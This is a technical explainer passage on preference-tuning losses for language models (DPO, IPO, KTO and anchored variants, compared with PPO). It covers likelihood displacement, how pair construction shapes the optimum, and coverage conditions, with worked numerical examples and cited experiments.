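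Razin and colleagues showed how badly this can go by training models on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one-token responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose. The model represents tokens as vectors, and the update favours tokens aligned with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels much of the negative meaning the two words share, and what remains may point towards an opposite word. When they trained Llama 3 8B to favour "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" also collapsed, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went mostly to harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

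### Which pairs provoke it

The dot product is expensive to compute for every pair, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper stand-in, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If *H*_c and *H*_r are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, the score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\|H_c\|^2$$

This has the same form as the change in the chosen response above, with the sign reversed. To test it, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. The chosen responses lost more probability as the score rose, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring group. Earlier work had suspected that the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other mattered, but it barely predicted these changes. The effect depends on how similar the two responses are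 inside the model, and responses that share most of their words can still have little similarity there.

In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. The internal vectors of different responses nearly always have positive dot products, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

The most worrying pairs are those in which both responses are of the same kind. In their largest test, Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. They sampled two responses to each request from the model itself and labelled refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused often, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training the models against the losing refusals made them less likely to refuse at all. After DPO, the refusal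 rate on the training requests had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B.

The damage occurred even though the pairs were on-policy and the labels were reasonable, so builders can't rely on either property to prevent it. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the chosen response did. Most of those pairs contrasted a refusal with an answer that complied. When training is meant to teach a decision, a simpler version of this filter is to drop pairs whose two responses make the same decision.

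*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the problem to the rejected response. Its example is a pair whose chosen response has probability 0.4 under the reference model and whose rejected response has 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to its maximum of 1 would add only 0.92 to the difference in log-ratios. Cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.001 adds 4.6, and each further hundredfold cut adds another 4.6. Lowering the rejected response's probability alone can therefore bring the loss close to its minimum, even if the chosen response also loses most of its probability.

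Cho and colleagues also stress that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected probability grows as one over that probability. The missing floor is a real asymmetry, but this slope overstates the danger for a real model. A change in the parameters moves a small probability by a proportionally small amount, so the two factors cancel and no such term appears in the gradient above.

According to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, the rejected side does not generally determine what the model ends up writing. They split DPO's gradient into its chosen and rejected halves and checked, throughout training, whether each half moved the model towards the answers it would finally give. For a Pythia-2.8B model trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen half contributed most to this movement on new prompts of the same kind. On prompts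 from another dataset, the chosen half contributed more early in training and the rejected half contributed more later.

Rejected responses that are already improbable cause a different problem. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) calls them easy negatives and attributes to them a squeezing effect, in which probability concentrates on the outputs that were already most probable. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and a single step (of size 1, on the tokens' raw scores) pushes down the last one. The new probabilities are about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The second and third tokens lost probability even though nothing in the data concerned them. The upward push on the chosen response offsets this effect at the first token where the two responses differ, but not after that, because the responses then follow different prefixes. *Gradient-Gated DPO*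 (2026) describes the same pattern, with chosen and rejected responses both becoming less probable and the least probable text suppressed most.

A pair is therefore risky if its responses are too alike for the model to separate, or if the rejected response is so unlike what the model writes that lowering its probability mainly makes the model's already likely outputs more likely.

The starting model matters too. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use the identity

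$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative after any change to the policy. In the toy case with two answers at 50% each, moving to 82% and 18% gives log-ratios of about +0.49 and −1.01, which average −0.26. For borrowed datasets, the original DPO paper recommends first fine-tuning the model on the chosen responses. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average implicit reward has to fall. It did fall with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, but it stayed above zero in a run without the fine-tuning. When both responses come from the reference model, the identity constrains only the average over both, so the implicit reward of the chosen responses can still rise if that of the rejected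 ones falls more.

A fall in the chosen reply's probability therefore doesn't prove that training failed. In *Differential Information*, Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the fall to the policy spreading its probability over many acceptable answers. They find that this seems to help general instruction-following, whereas factual question answering benefits from concentrating probability on fewer answers. Losing probability on one reply in the dataset does little harm for open-ended advice, where many other replies would be acceptable, but a lot when few answers are acceptable and the nearest alternative is wrong, as with refusals.

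### The density ratio of the two sides

So far the reward has been something that annotators supply through their labels. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, ask what DPO converges to when nobody knows whether the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let π_c be the distribution of the chosen responses to a prompt and π_r that of the rejected ones, and assume that the dataset draws the two independently. Then the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

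$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Pan and colleagues prove this by differentiating the loss with respect to the policy, but there is a shorter way to see it. Take any two responses, *a* and *b*, and look only at the pairs that contain both. Response *a* is on the chosen side with a frequency proportional to π_c(*a*)π_r(*b*), and *b* with one proportional to π_c(*b*)π_r(*a*). The share of these pairs that *a* wins is therefore

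$$\frac{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)}{\pi_c(a)\,\pi_r(b)+\pi_c(b)\,\pi_r(a)}=\sigma\big(s(a)-s(b)\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_c(y)}{\pi_r(y)}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with *s* as the score. When the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, the labels look exactly as if annotators had scored each response by the log of the ratio between its frequency on the chosen side and its frequency on the rejected side. DPO then multiplies the response's reference probability by e^(*s*/β), as it would with any score.

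Suppose that there are three possible replies to the student with the late assignment: polite, brief and curt.

| | Polite | Brief | Curt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Writer of the chosen side | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Writer of the rejected side | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Optimum with beta at 1 | 74.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
| Optimum with beta at 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.06% | close to 0 |

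The chosen writer produces the polite reply only 60% of the time, but at β = 0.1 the optimal model produces it almost always, because the exponent 1/β raises the ratio to the tenth power. Training moves toward this optimum but usually stops long before reaching it.

If a better-mannered writer takes over the rejected side and gives the polite reply 60% of the time, the brief one 10% and the curt one 30%, the ratios become 1, 3 and 0.33. With beta at 1, the optimum is now 34% polite, 61% brief and 5% curt. With beta at 0.1, it is almost entirely brief. The optimum favors the brief reply because the new writer seldom uses it, even though nobody has changed their mind about which reply is best.

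### When annotators choose the sides

Independence between the chosen and rejected responses is a strong assumption. It roughly holds when one source writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, as in SPIN. It fails in ordinary annotation, where an annotator picks the better of two existing drafts, because whether a draft is chosen then depends on the draft it was compared with.

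When labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's optimum is the ideal policy from the start of the derivation, π_ref times e^(*r*/β), regardless of who wrote the drafts. Suppose annotators score the polite, brief and curt replies 2, 1 and 0, and one writer supplies both drafts, using each reply a third of the time. With beta at 1 and the same reference model, the optimum is 78% polite, 17% brief and 4% curt. A writer with different habits would change how often each comparison occurs but not this optimum, as long as all three replies still appeared.

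If we instead put the overall frequencies of the chosen and rejected replies into the density-ratio formula, we get 76%, 19% and 5%. The results differ because labeling makes the chosen and rejected replies in a pair statistically dependent. Polite replies make up 20% of all rejected replies, but only 13% of those rejected in favor of the curt reply.

The writers still matter under Bradley-Terry labels, but less directly. A reply they never produce is never compared, so the loss does not determine its reward. A real network can represent only some reward functions, so it learns an approximation, which will be closest where the data has the most pairs.

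### The writers as part of the reward

Most datasets lie between these two cases. Labelled pairs of samples from the same model are close to the Bradley-Terry case. Pairs that always take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model are close to the density-ratio case, where the choice of those two models defines the reward. DPO then makes the trained model do more of whatever the strong model does more often than the weak one, whether or not it is related to quality.

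Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work this out for single features of style. If the chosen writer shows a feature with frequency *p*_c and the rejected writer with frequency *p*_r, someone who looked only at that feature could guess the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Say the chosen writer uses bulleted lists in 80% of its answers and the rejected writer in 30%. Lists alone then identify the chosen answer with 75% accuracy, and more data from the same two writers doesn't reduce that. If the writers differed in nothing else, Pan and colleagues' formula would multiply the model's odds of using a list by 9.3 with beta at 1, and by about five billion with beta at 0.1. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, a small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points on four benchmarks from pairs written by many models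 and judged by a language model. It lost 0.1 points on average when the prompts were the same but the pairs came from a larger and a smaller model, with one always chosen and the other always rejected. The two conditions differ in labelling as well as the number of writers, but Curci and colleagues found that adding writers without a judge recovered part of the loss for most models.

A reward model fitted to the same pairs would learn the same log-ratio, since it uses the same Bradley-Terry loss. But its developer can score some of the policy's own answers, notice that lists always score higher, and repair the reward model before any policy trains on it. DPO trains the policy directly on the pairs, so there is no separate reward model to check and repair first.

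The formula also works in reverse, from a target to the writers needed to reach it. Won and colleagues derive the case in which the chosen responses come from the reference model itself. To reach a target policy π\*, the rejected side should follow

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose the target is 80% polite, 15% brief and 5% curt, and the reference model is still 50%, 30% and 20%. With beta at 1, the rejected writer has to be much ruder than the reference model, at 18% polite, 35% brief and 47% curt. With beta at 0.1, it has to be only slightly ruder, at 46%, 31% and 22%. At the values of beta people normally use, a small difference between the two writers is enough to specify a large change in the policy, even if the difference is accidental.

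Pan and colleagues consider a form of DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes new rejected responses at each step. When beta is small, every pair's weight stays near one half, and because the gradient of a policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, the pushes down on the rejected responses nearly cancel out. Training is then approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a mild penalty for drift. Starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT with UltraFeedback prompts, this form of DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 37.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. The source of the chosen responses therefore determines nearly the whole training target, which fits Pan and colleagues' broader finding that the quality of the chosen response matters more than that of the rejected one.

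## What IPO, KTO and anchored losses ask of the data

DPO's loss keeps falling as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's, whether or not the chosen response becomes more probable. IPO sets a finite target for that gap, KTO doesn't need pairs, and anchored losses specify whether the chosen response's probability should rise or fall. These methods therefore suit different kinds of data.

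### Why unanimous labels push DPO without limit

Let the gap *h* be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. DPO's loss, −log σ(β*h*), keeps falling as *h* grows, so only contrary labels can limit the gap. Suppose many annotators compare the polite and the curt reply to the student, and 80% choose the polite one. The average loss is then lowest when σ(β*h*) is 0.8, which means a gap of 13.9 if β is 0.1. If everyone chooses the polite reply, the gap grows for as long as training continues, and even with a larger β the policy's probability of writing the curt reply approaches zero.

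Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues identified this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) as a remedy. They point out that small samples can be unanimous by chance. If 80% of people would choose the polite reply, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and with only one annotator the label is always unanimous. They expect training with a reward model to suffer less, because in practice the reward model underfits such labels and gives finite scores.

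IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared distance from a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant τ (tau) plays the same role as beta. With τ at 0.1, the target gap is 5, which means the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The pair in the DPO example, with log-ratios of +2 and −3, is already at this target. Its IPO loss is zero and it no longer moves the policy, while under DPO it keeps most of its initial weight. If training on other pairs widens the gap to 8, IPO pulls it back towards 5, while DPO keeps widening it.

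When labels disagree, IPO settles at a gap in proportion to the majority's lead:

| Labels for the polite reply | DPO's final gap (β = 0.1) | IPO's final gap (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 5.0 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the theory on toy problems with three possible responses and no language model. When one response won all its comparisons, DPO gave it all the probability at every value of τ they tried. When a response never won, DPO reduced its probability to zero. IPO stayed closer to the reference model as τ grew.

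### Pairs whose labels are fixed by construction

The argument applies most strongly to synthetic pairs. Human annotators may disagree about similar pairs, which limits how strongly DPO favours the features those pairs share. But a builder who pairs drafts with their revisions always labels the revision as chosen. If the reviser adds an apology to every draft, apologies appear on the chosen side and never on the rejected side, and DPO can always lower its loss by favouring them more. IPO limits how strongly the model learns to favour them.

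IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, regardless of how much the revision matters. A revision that corrects a false claim and one that moves a comma both have a target gap of 5, so the builder should remove trivial revisions before training.

IPO also allows likelihood displacement. Log-ratios of +2 and −3, of +6 and +1, and of −4 and −9 all have the target gap of 5, so all three pairs have zero loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes more generally that IPO controls the ratio between the two responses' probabilities but doesn't keep either probability near its starting value.

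A finite target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, a policy with zero IPO loss still ranks that response higher. Suppose the gap is 8, or about 3,000 to 1. Reaching an IPO target of 5 reduces the gap to 3, so the policy still favours the rejected response by about 20 to 1. Revised-better pairs made from the model's own drafts are especially prone to this problem, because the model gives its own draft a high probability and would seldom write the revision word for word. Setting τ below 0.0625 would fix this example, but it would also let every other pair move further. The wrong order may do little harm if the policy has still learned the improvement and applies it elsewhere.

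The writer of the data affects IPO's optimum in a way that it doesn't affect DPO's. For independent drafts from one writer μ, judged by annotators, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{P(y\,\succ\,\mu)/\tau}$$

where *P*(*y* ≻ μ) is the response's average chance of beating a draft from μ. Take annotators who score the polite, brief and curt replies 2, 1 and 0. If the writer uses all three equally often, IPO with τ at 0.1 raises the odds of polite against brief by a factor of 7.7. If the writer is curt 80% of the time and splits the rest evenly, the factor falls to 5.3, because both better replies usually beat a curt one. With these labels, DPO's optimum is the same for both writers. A builder using IPO should therefore choose competing drafts that are hard enough to separate good replies from very good ones.

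This derivation doesn't cover revised pairs, because the chosen and rejected responses come from different processes and no annotator compares them. For such pairs, IPO is better understood as a way to cap the gap than as a way to find the best policy under a stated objective.

### Does the cap help in practice?

The evidence from language models is much thinner than the theory, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left such experiments to later work.

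A test of the argument about fixed labels comes from Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, who trained Llama 2 7B to imitate individual users' writing. They made pairs with fixed labels by always choosing the user's real text over a sample from the model. They then tried DPO on pairs with a different construction, in which the model wrote both responses and a program preferred the one that shared more words with the user's text. The scores below are ROUGE-1, a measure of that word overlap:

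| Task | SFT model | DPO, user's text against model's | DPO, both from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.367 | 0.249 | 0.448 |
| Product reviews | 0.441 | 0.327 | 0.496 |
| News headlines | 0.224 | 0.164 | 0.251 |
| Book reviews | 0.308 | 0.332 | 0.383 |

Fixed labels are not enough to cause the damage in the middle column, although it looks like the overfitting that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues predicted. The labels in the last column were fixed too, by a program, and there DPO improved on the SFT model in every task. The damage more likely arose because authorship predicted the label in the first kind of pair, so DPO could reduce its loss by learning to tell a person's text from a model's. The program also selected pairs by the same measure that the table reports, which probably inflates the results in the last column.

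Jin and colleagues also compared DPO with several variants, citing IPO and KTO among them, and kept DPO because it was more stable and performed better. This does not refute the theory, because the theory describes where training would eventually end, and a developer who makes one or two passes at a low learning rate may stop long before DPO's gaps become extreme. IPO is most worth trying when labels are fixed, training is long, and the gap on the training pairs keeps growing after held-out quality has stopped improving.

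*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels as well, on the grounds that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. IPO's target is bounded, but its gradient grows in proportion to the distance from that target. A mislabelled pair at a gap of −20 has a gradient five times as large as it had at the start of training. Under DPO, a pair's gradient can never be more than twice as large as it was at the start.

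### KTO and labels without partners

Products collect far more ratings of single responses than comparisons. A user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the one answer they received, with no second answer to compare it to. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a loss for such labels. The name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

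Let *r* be the log-ratio of one response and *z*₀ the reference point. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big] & \text{for a good response}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))\big] & \text{for a bad response}\end{cases}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much desirable and undesirable examples count. In principle, *z*₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses. A desirable example's log-ratio has to exceed this average for the example to count as a success. If the policy raises the example's probability only through a crude change that also moves it further from the reference model overall, *z*₀ rises too and cancels the gain.

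Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate *z*₀ from the batch. They match each prompt with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative result with zero. If the model has already had supervised fine-tuning on the same good examples, they suggest setting *z*₀ to zero.

When responses are compared in pairs, both answer the same prompt, so anything that affects them equally cancels out. A single rating mixes the quality of the answer with the circumstances of the question, and the loss can't separate the two. For example, students who ask about late assignments may be annoyed and press thumbs-down on whatever they read, and KTO would then make even a polite reply less probable. KTO uses one reference point for the whole batch, so it doesn't correct for topics that attract low ratings. A builder can check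 for this problem by comparing the share of thumbs-up across topics, and can reduce it by collecting ratings of several responses to the same prompt.

Programs can supply unpaired labels too. *MR-Align* (2025) uses KTO to make reasoning models more factual, with a binary label for each response. Existing pairs are also easy to convert by marking the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this conversion naive. If both answers in a pair are wrong, it still marks one as good.

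### When one label is much more common

Most logs are lopsided. With equal weights, ten thousand thumbs-down would swamp one thousand thumbs-up, and training would mostly consist of lowering probabilities. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

$$1\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U}\;\le\;\frac32$$

where *n*_D and *n*_U are the numbers of good and bad examples. For the log above, λ_U can stay at 1 while λ_D goes to between 10 and 15. If 90% of the examples are good instead, λ_D stays at 1 and λ_U goes to between 6 and 9. The rule came from trial and error on benchmarks that mostly reward good answers. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better.

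The weights have large effects even on balanced data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter SFT model on UltraFeedback, halving λ_D cut its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 52.6 to 30.5. Doubling λ_D cut its GSM8K score from 53.5 to 43.0. Reweighting also magnifies errors in the rare class. If each thumbs-up counts as much as ten thumbs-down, so does each accidental thumbs-up. A small annotation budget is therefore best spent checking the rare labels by hand.

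### Noisy and contradictory labels

KTO's gradient is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest when the log-ratio *r* equals the reference point *z*₀ and shrinks as *r* moves away in either direction. With beta at 0.1, an example whose *r* is 50 above or below *z*₀ gets about 3% of the maximum weight. DPO, by contrast, gives almost the maximum weight to a pair whose log-ratios are in the wrong order by 50.

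KTO therefore nearly ignores a "good" response that the policy has learned to avoid. This helps if the label was a mistake, but hurts if the example was hard and the policy needed to learn from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise a lower beta and more passes through the data when KTO underfits in this way.

DPO and KTO also differ in how they handle contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the polite reply to the brief one, and beta is 0.1. DPO's optimum raises the reference model's odds of polite against brief by a factor of 58. If the reference model favoured brief by 100 to 1, DPO's optimum still favours it by 1.7 to 1, even though most annotators prefer polite. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, KTO keeps a net push towards the polite reply at any finite gap between the two, although the push weakens as the gap grows. That is desirable if the minority labels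 are mistakes. If they come from users who need brief replies, KTO trains the model against those users' preference, which Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge as a fairness problem.

The KTO paper recommends KTO for binary labels and for noisy or contradictory pairs, and DPO for pairs with little noise and little contradiction. The case for IPO seems to conflict with this advice, but it concerns a later stage of training. Clean labels are worth fitting closely, which favours DPO early on. The danger comes from continuing to fit them afterwards, because DPO widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses without limit when labels are clean and consistent. KTO has no finite target for unanimous labels either, although its gradient shrinks as the model fits them.

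### What the KTO experiments found

Ethayarajh and colleagues split ordinary preference pairs into single examples for KTO, so that it learned from the same text as DPO. The 7-billion-parameter SFT model scored 39.0 on GSM8K before preference training on UltraFeedback, 40.0 after DPO and 53.5 after KTO. When they kept only one response from each pair, which halved the data, KTO still reached 50.0.

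They then discarded up to 90% of the good examples for Llama 7B, kept all the bad ones, and set λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. Removing 90% of the good examples cut the total by 45%, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set. In another test on the OpenAssistant dataset, they kept one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. Mistral 7B trained with KTO then beat the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO on all the pairs. The 90% confidence intervals were nearly four points either way, so this result shows that KTO can work with unpaired data, but not that it outperforms DPO.

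The larger models, Llama 13B and 30B, did about as well with KTO alone as with supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO, whereas models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. In later results, Llama 3 8B had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate without fine-tuning (11.3% against 10.6%) but a slightly lower GSM8K score (57.9 against 60.2).

These experiments date from 2024 and mostly use base models that are weak by current standards. A weak model has much to gain from imitating good examples, and KTO always pushes the model towards them. Most developers now start from strong models, whose own outputs may be better than the "good" examples.

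### Anchoring the loss to the model's own quality

The central objection in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is that a label records that one response is better than another, or that a user liked it, but not whether it is better than what the model would have written. Suppose the chosen responses score 8 out of 10 and the rejected ones 6, while the model's own answers usually score 9. Making the chosen responses more probable could then make the model worse. This case is realistic, since about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct.

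Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) uses a different loss for each situation. Let *r̂*_c and *r̂*_r be the implicit rewards, which already include beta:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_c)+\sigma(\hat r_r)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(\hat r_c)-\sigma(\hat r_c-\hat r_r)$$

APO-zero uses separate loss terms to raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both probabilities, but lowers the rejected response's more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues predict that APO-zero will work better when the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and APO-down when they are worse.

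The three outcomes that DPO and IPO could not tell apart show the difference, with beta and τ both at 0.1:

| Outcome | Log-ratios | DPO loss | IPO loss | APO-zero loss | APO-down loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They part | +2, −3 | 0.474 | 0 | −0.124 | −0.073 |
| Both rise | +6, +1 | 0.474 | 0 | −0.121 | +0.023 |
| Both fall | −4, −9 | 0.474 | 0 | −0.112 | −0.221 |

APO-down strongly favours the last outcome. APO-zero favours the first, but only slightly, and it doesn't guarantee that the chosen response gains probability. At the start of training, its gradient points in the same direction as DPO's, so a pair whose responses are too alike inside the model can still lower the chosen response's probability. The two methods differ later in training. If the implicit rewards have fallen to −0.5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one, APO-zero pushes the chosen response up 35 times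 as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, so the chosen response can recover. DPO always pushes the two equally hard, and by then both pushes are weak. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues observed a matching pattern on held-out pairs, where DPO's rewards first followed those of APO-zero and then fell towards those of APO-down.

Their warning about KTO follows from its reference point, which is a KL divergence. Because a KL divergence is never negative, KTO pushes every good example to become more probable than it was under the reference model. This push to imitate may explain why KTO could do without supervised fine-tuning, but it can also harm a model that is already better than its "good" examples. They tested five losses on each of four datasets. A paired version of KTO scored below DPO on average when judges had picked the winners from existing responses, and above it when a stronger model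 had written or revised the winners. However, they used one learning rate for all the preference losses, and Ethayarajh and colleagues find that KTO usually needs a learning rate two to ten times DPO's.

Thumbs-up labels therefore go out of date as models improve. A reply that users of last year's model liked may be worse than what the current model writes by default. Before reusing logged ratings, a builder can sample the current model on the same prompts and have a reward model or a person compare its answers with the stored ones. Real datasets will contain some replies that are better than the current model's and some that are worse, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest using a similar check to choose the APO variant for each pair.

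Weak chosen responses don't always require a special loss. Olmo 3's developers used ordinary DPO on pairs of a weak completion and an even weaker one. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) reports a student model that scored 76.0% on grade-school mathematics, then 81.5% after one course of training on weak data and 46.4% after another. The result evidently depends on how the training uses weak responses as well as how weak they are.

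The right anchor also does not supply abilities that the stored responses lack. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, the final training of SmolLM3, a small open model, used APO and no reinforcement learning. Later training with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers nearly doubled the score of the model's direct-answer mode on the AIME 2025 competition problems, compared with offline methods such as APO.

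### Matching the label to the loss

| Loss | Labels it needs | Failure it guards against | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairs, preferably with little noise | Mistaking a hard or unpopular prompt for a bad response | Unanimous labels widen the gap without limit; the chosen response may lose probability |
| IPO | Pairs, including those with fixed labels | Unlimited widening of the gap | Both responses may lose probability; trivial and important differences have the same target |
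| KTO | Single responses marked good or bad, with weights to balance the classes | Fitting labels that strongly contradict the rest of the data | Imitating "good" examples that are worse than the model; blaming a response for its prompt |
| APO-zero | Pairs whose chosen response is better than the model's own | Letting the chosen response sink once the rejected one is already improbable | Imitating chosen responses that are worse than the model |
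| APO-down | Pairs whose chosen response is worse than the model's own | Imitating those weaker responses | Suppressing good responses if the builder has underrated them |

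## Pairs unlike the SFT model's own output, under DPO and under PPO

Developers often train on pairs of responses that their SFT model would almost never generate, because public datasets and stronger models are inexpensive sources of such pairs. DPO's loss constrains the policy only on those stored responses, while PPO scores and penalizes responses the policy generates during training.

### A response that the data never mentions

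Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, show the difference with three possible responses and a single pair. Suppose the reference model answers the student politely half the time and curtly half the time, and never writes a third reply, which is gibberish. The only pair prefers the polite reply to the curt one. If the policy gives them probabilities *a* and *b*, the DPO loss is

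$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever *b* is zero and *a* is not. The formula doesn't include the probability of gibberish, so a policy that is polite 10% of the time and writes gibberish the other 90% has the same loss as one that is always polite.

PPO cannot end up at the gibberish policy, because it estimates the KL penalty from the policy's own samples. If the policy produces gibberish, the penalty includes that sample's log-ratio, which is infinite if the reference model gives gibberish a probability of zero. The formula for the ideal policy also rules out gibberish in this case, because a reference probability of zero stays zero for any finite reward.

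This protection has limits because real language models give every text some probability. Suppose the reference model writes gibberish once in a million attempts, and beta is 0.1. A gibberish sample from the 90% policy then has a log-ratio of 13.7, so the penalty reduces its reward by 1.37 points. PPO's optimum would still favour gibberish over the polite reply if the reward model scored it more than 1.31 points higher. With beta at 0.01, that threshold falls to 0.13 points. The reward model's training data therefore has to prevent scoring errors too large for the penalty to offset.

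The example shows what DPO's loss permits, but training may not produce that result. Because responses share model parameters, training on some of them also changes the probability of unseen ones, as in likelihood displacement. Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small neural networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using pairs that covered only some of the responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored uncovered responses too high, but PPO's penalty limited the effect on the policy.

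It has been proved that any policy PPO can reach with a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, and that the DPO loss has other minimizers that PPO cannot reach. Switching to DPO therefore doesn't remove the risk of exploiting a badly learned reward.

### What each route needs the reference model to cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) constructs a version of the counterexample with bounded true rewards and implicit rewards that are almost exactly right on both covered replies. This addresses the possible objection that the original relies on unanimous labels and lets the implicit reward of the third reply be arbitrarily wrong. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for the polite and curt replies are each 0.01 too low. With beta at 0.1, each reply has e^−0.1, or about 90%, of its ideal probability, and the remaining 10% goes to the third reply.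 An error of 0.05 would send 39% there. Because the reference model never writes that reply, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value under the shared objective is minus infinity.

Song and colleagues use this to separate two coverage conditions. Global coverage requires a constant *C*_glo such that, for every policy π,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

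Global coverage requires the reference model to give a reasonable probability to every response that any policy might write. Local coverage requires the same kind of bound, with a constant *C*_ε, but only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε. It can be proved that DPO and IPO need global coverage for any performance guarantee, and that local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning with a reward model.

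The reason is that reinforcement learning keeps the policy close to the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between −*R* and *R*, moving away from the reference model can raise the average score by at most 2*R*. The penalty for moving cannot exceed that gain at the optimum, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{2R}{\beta}$$

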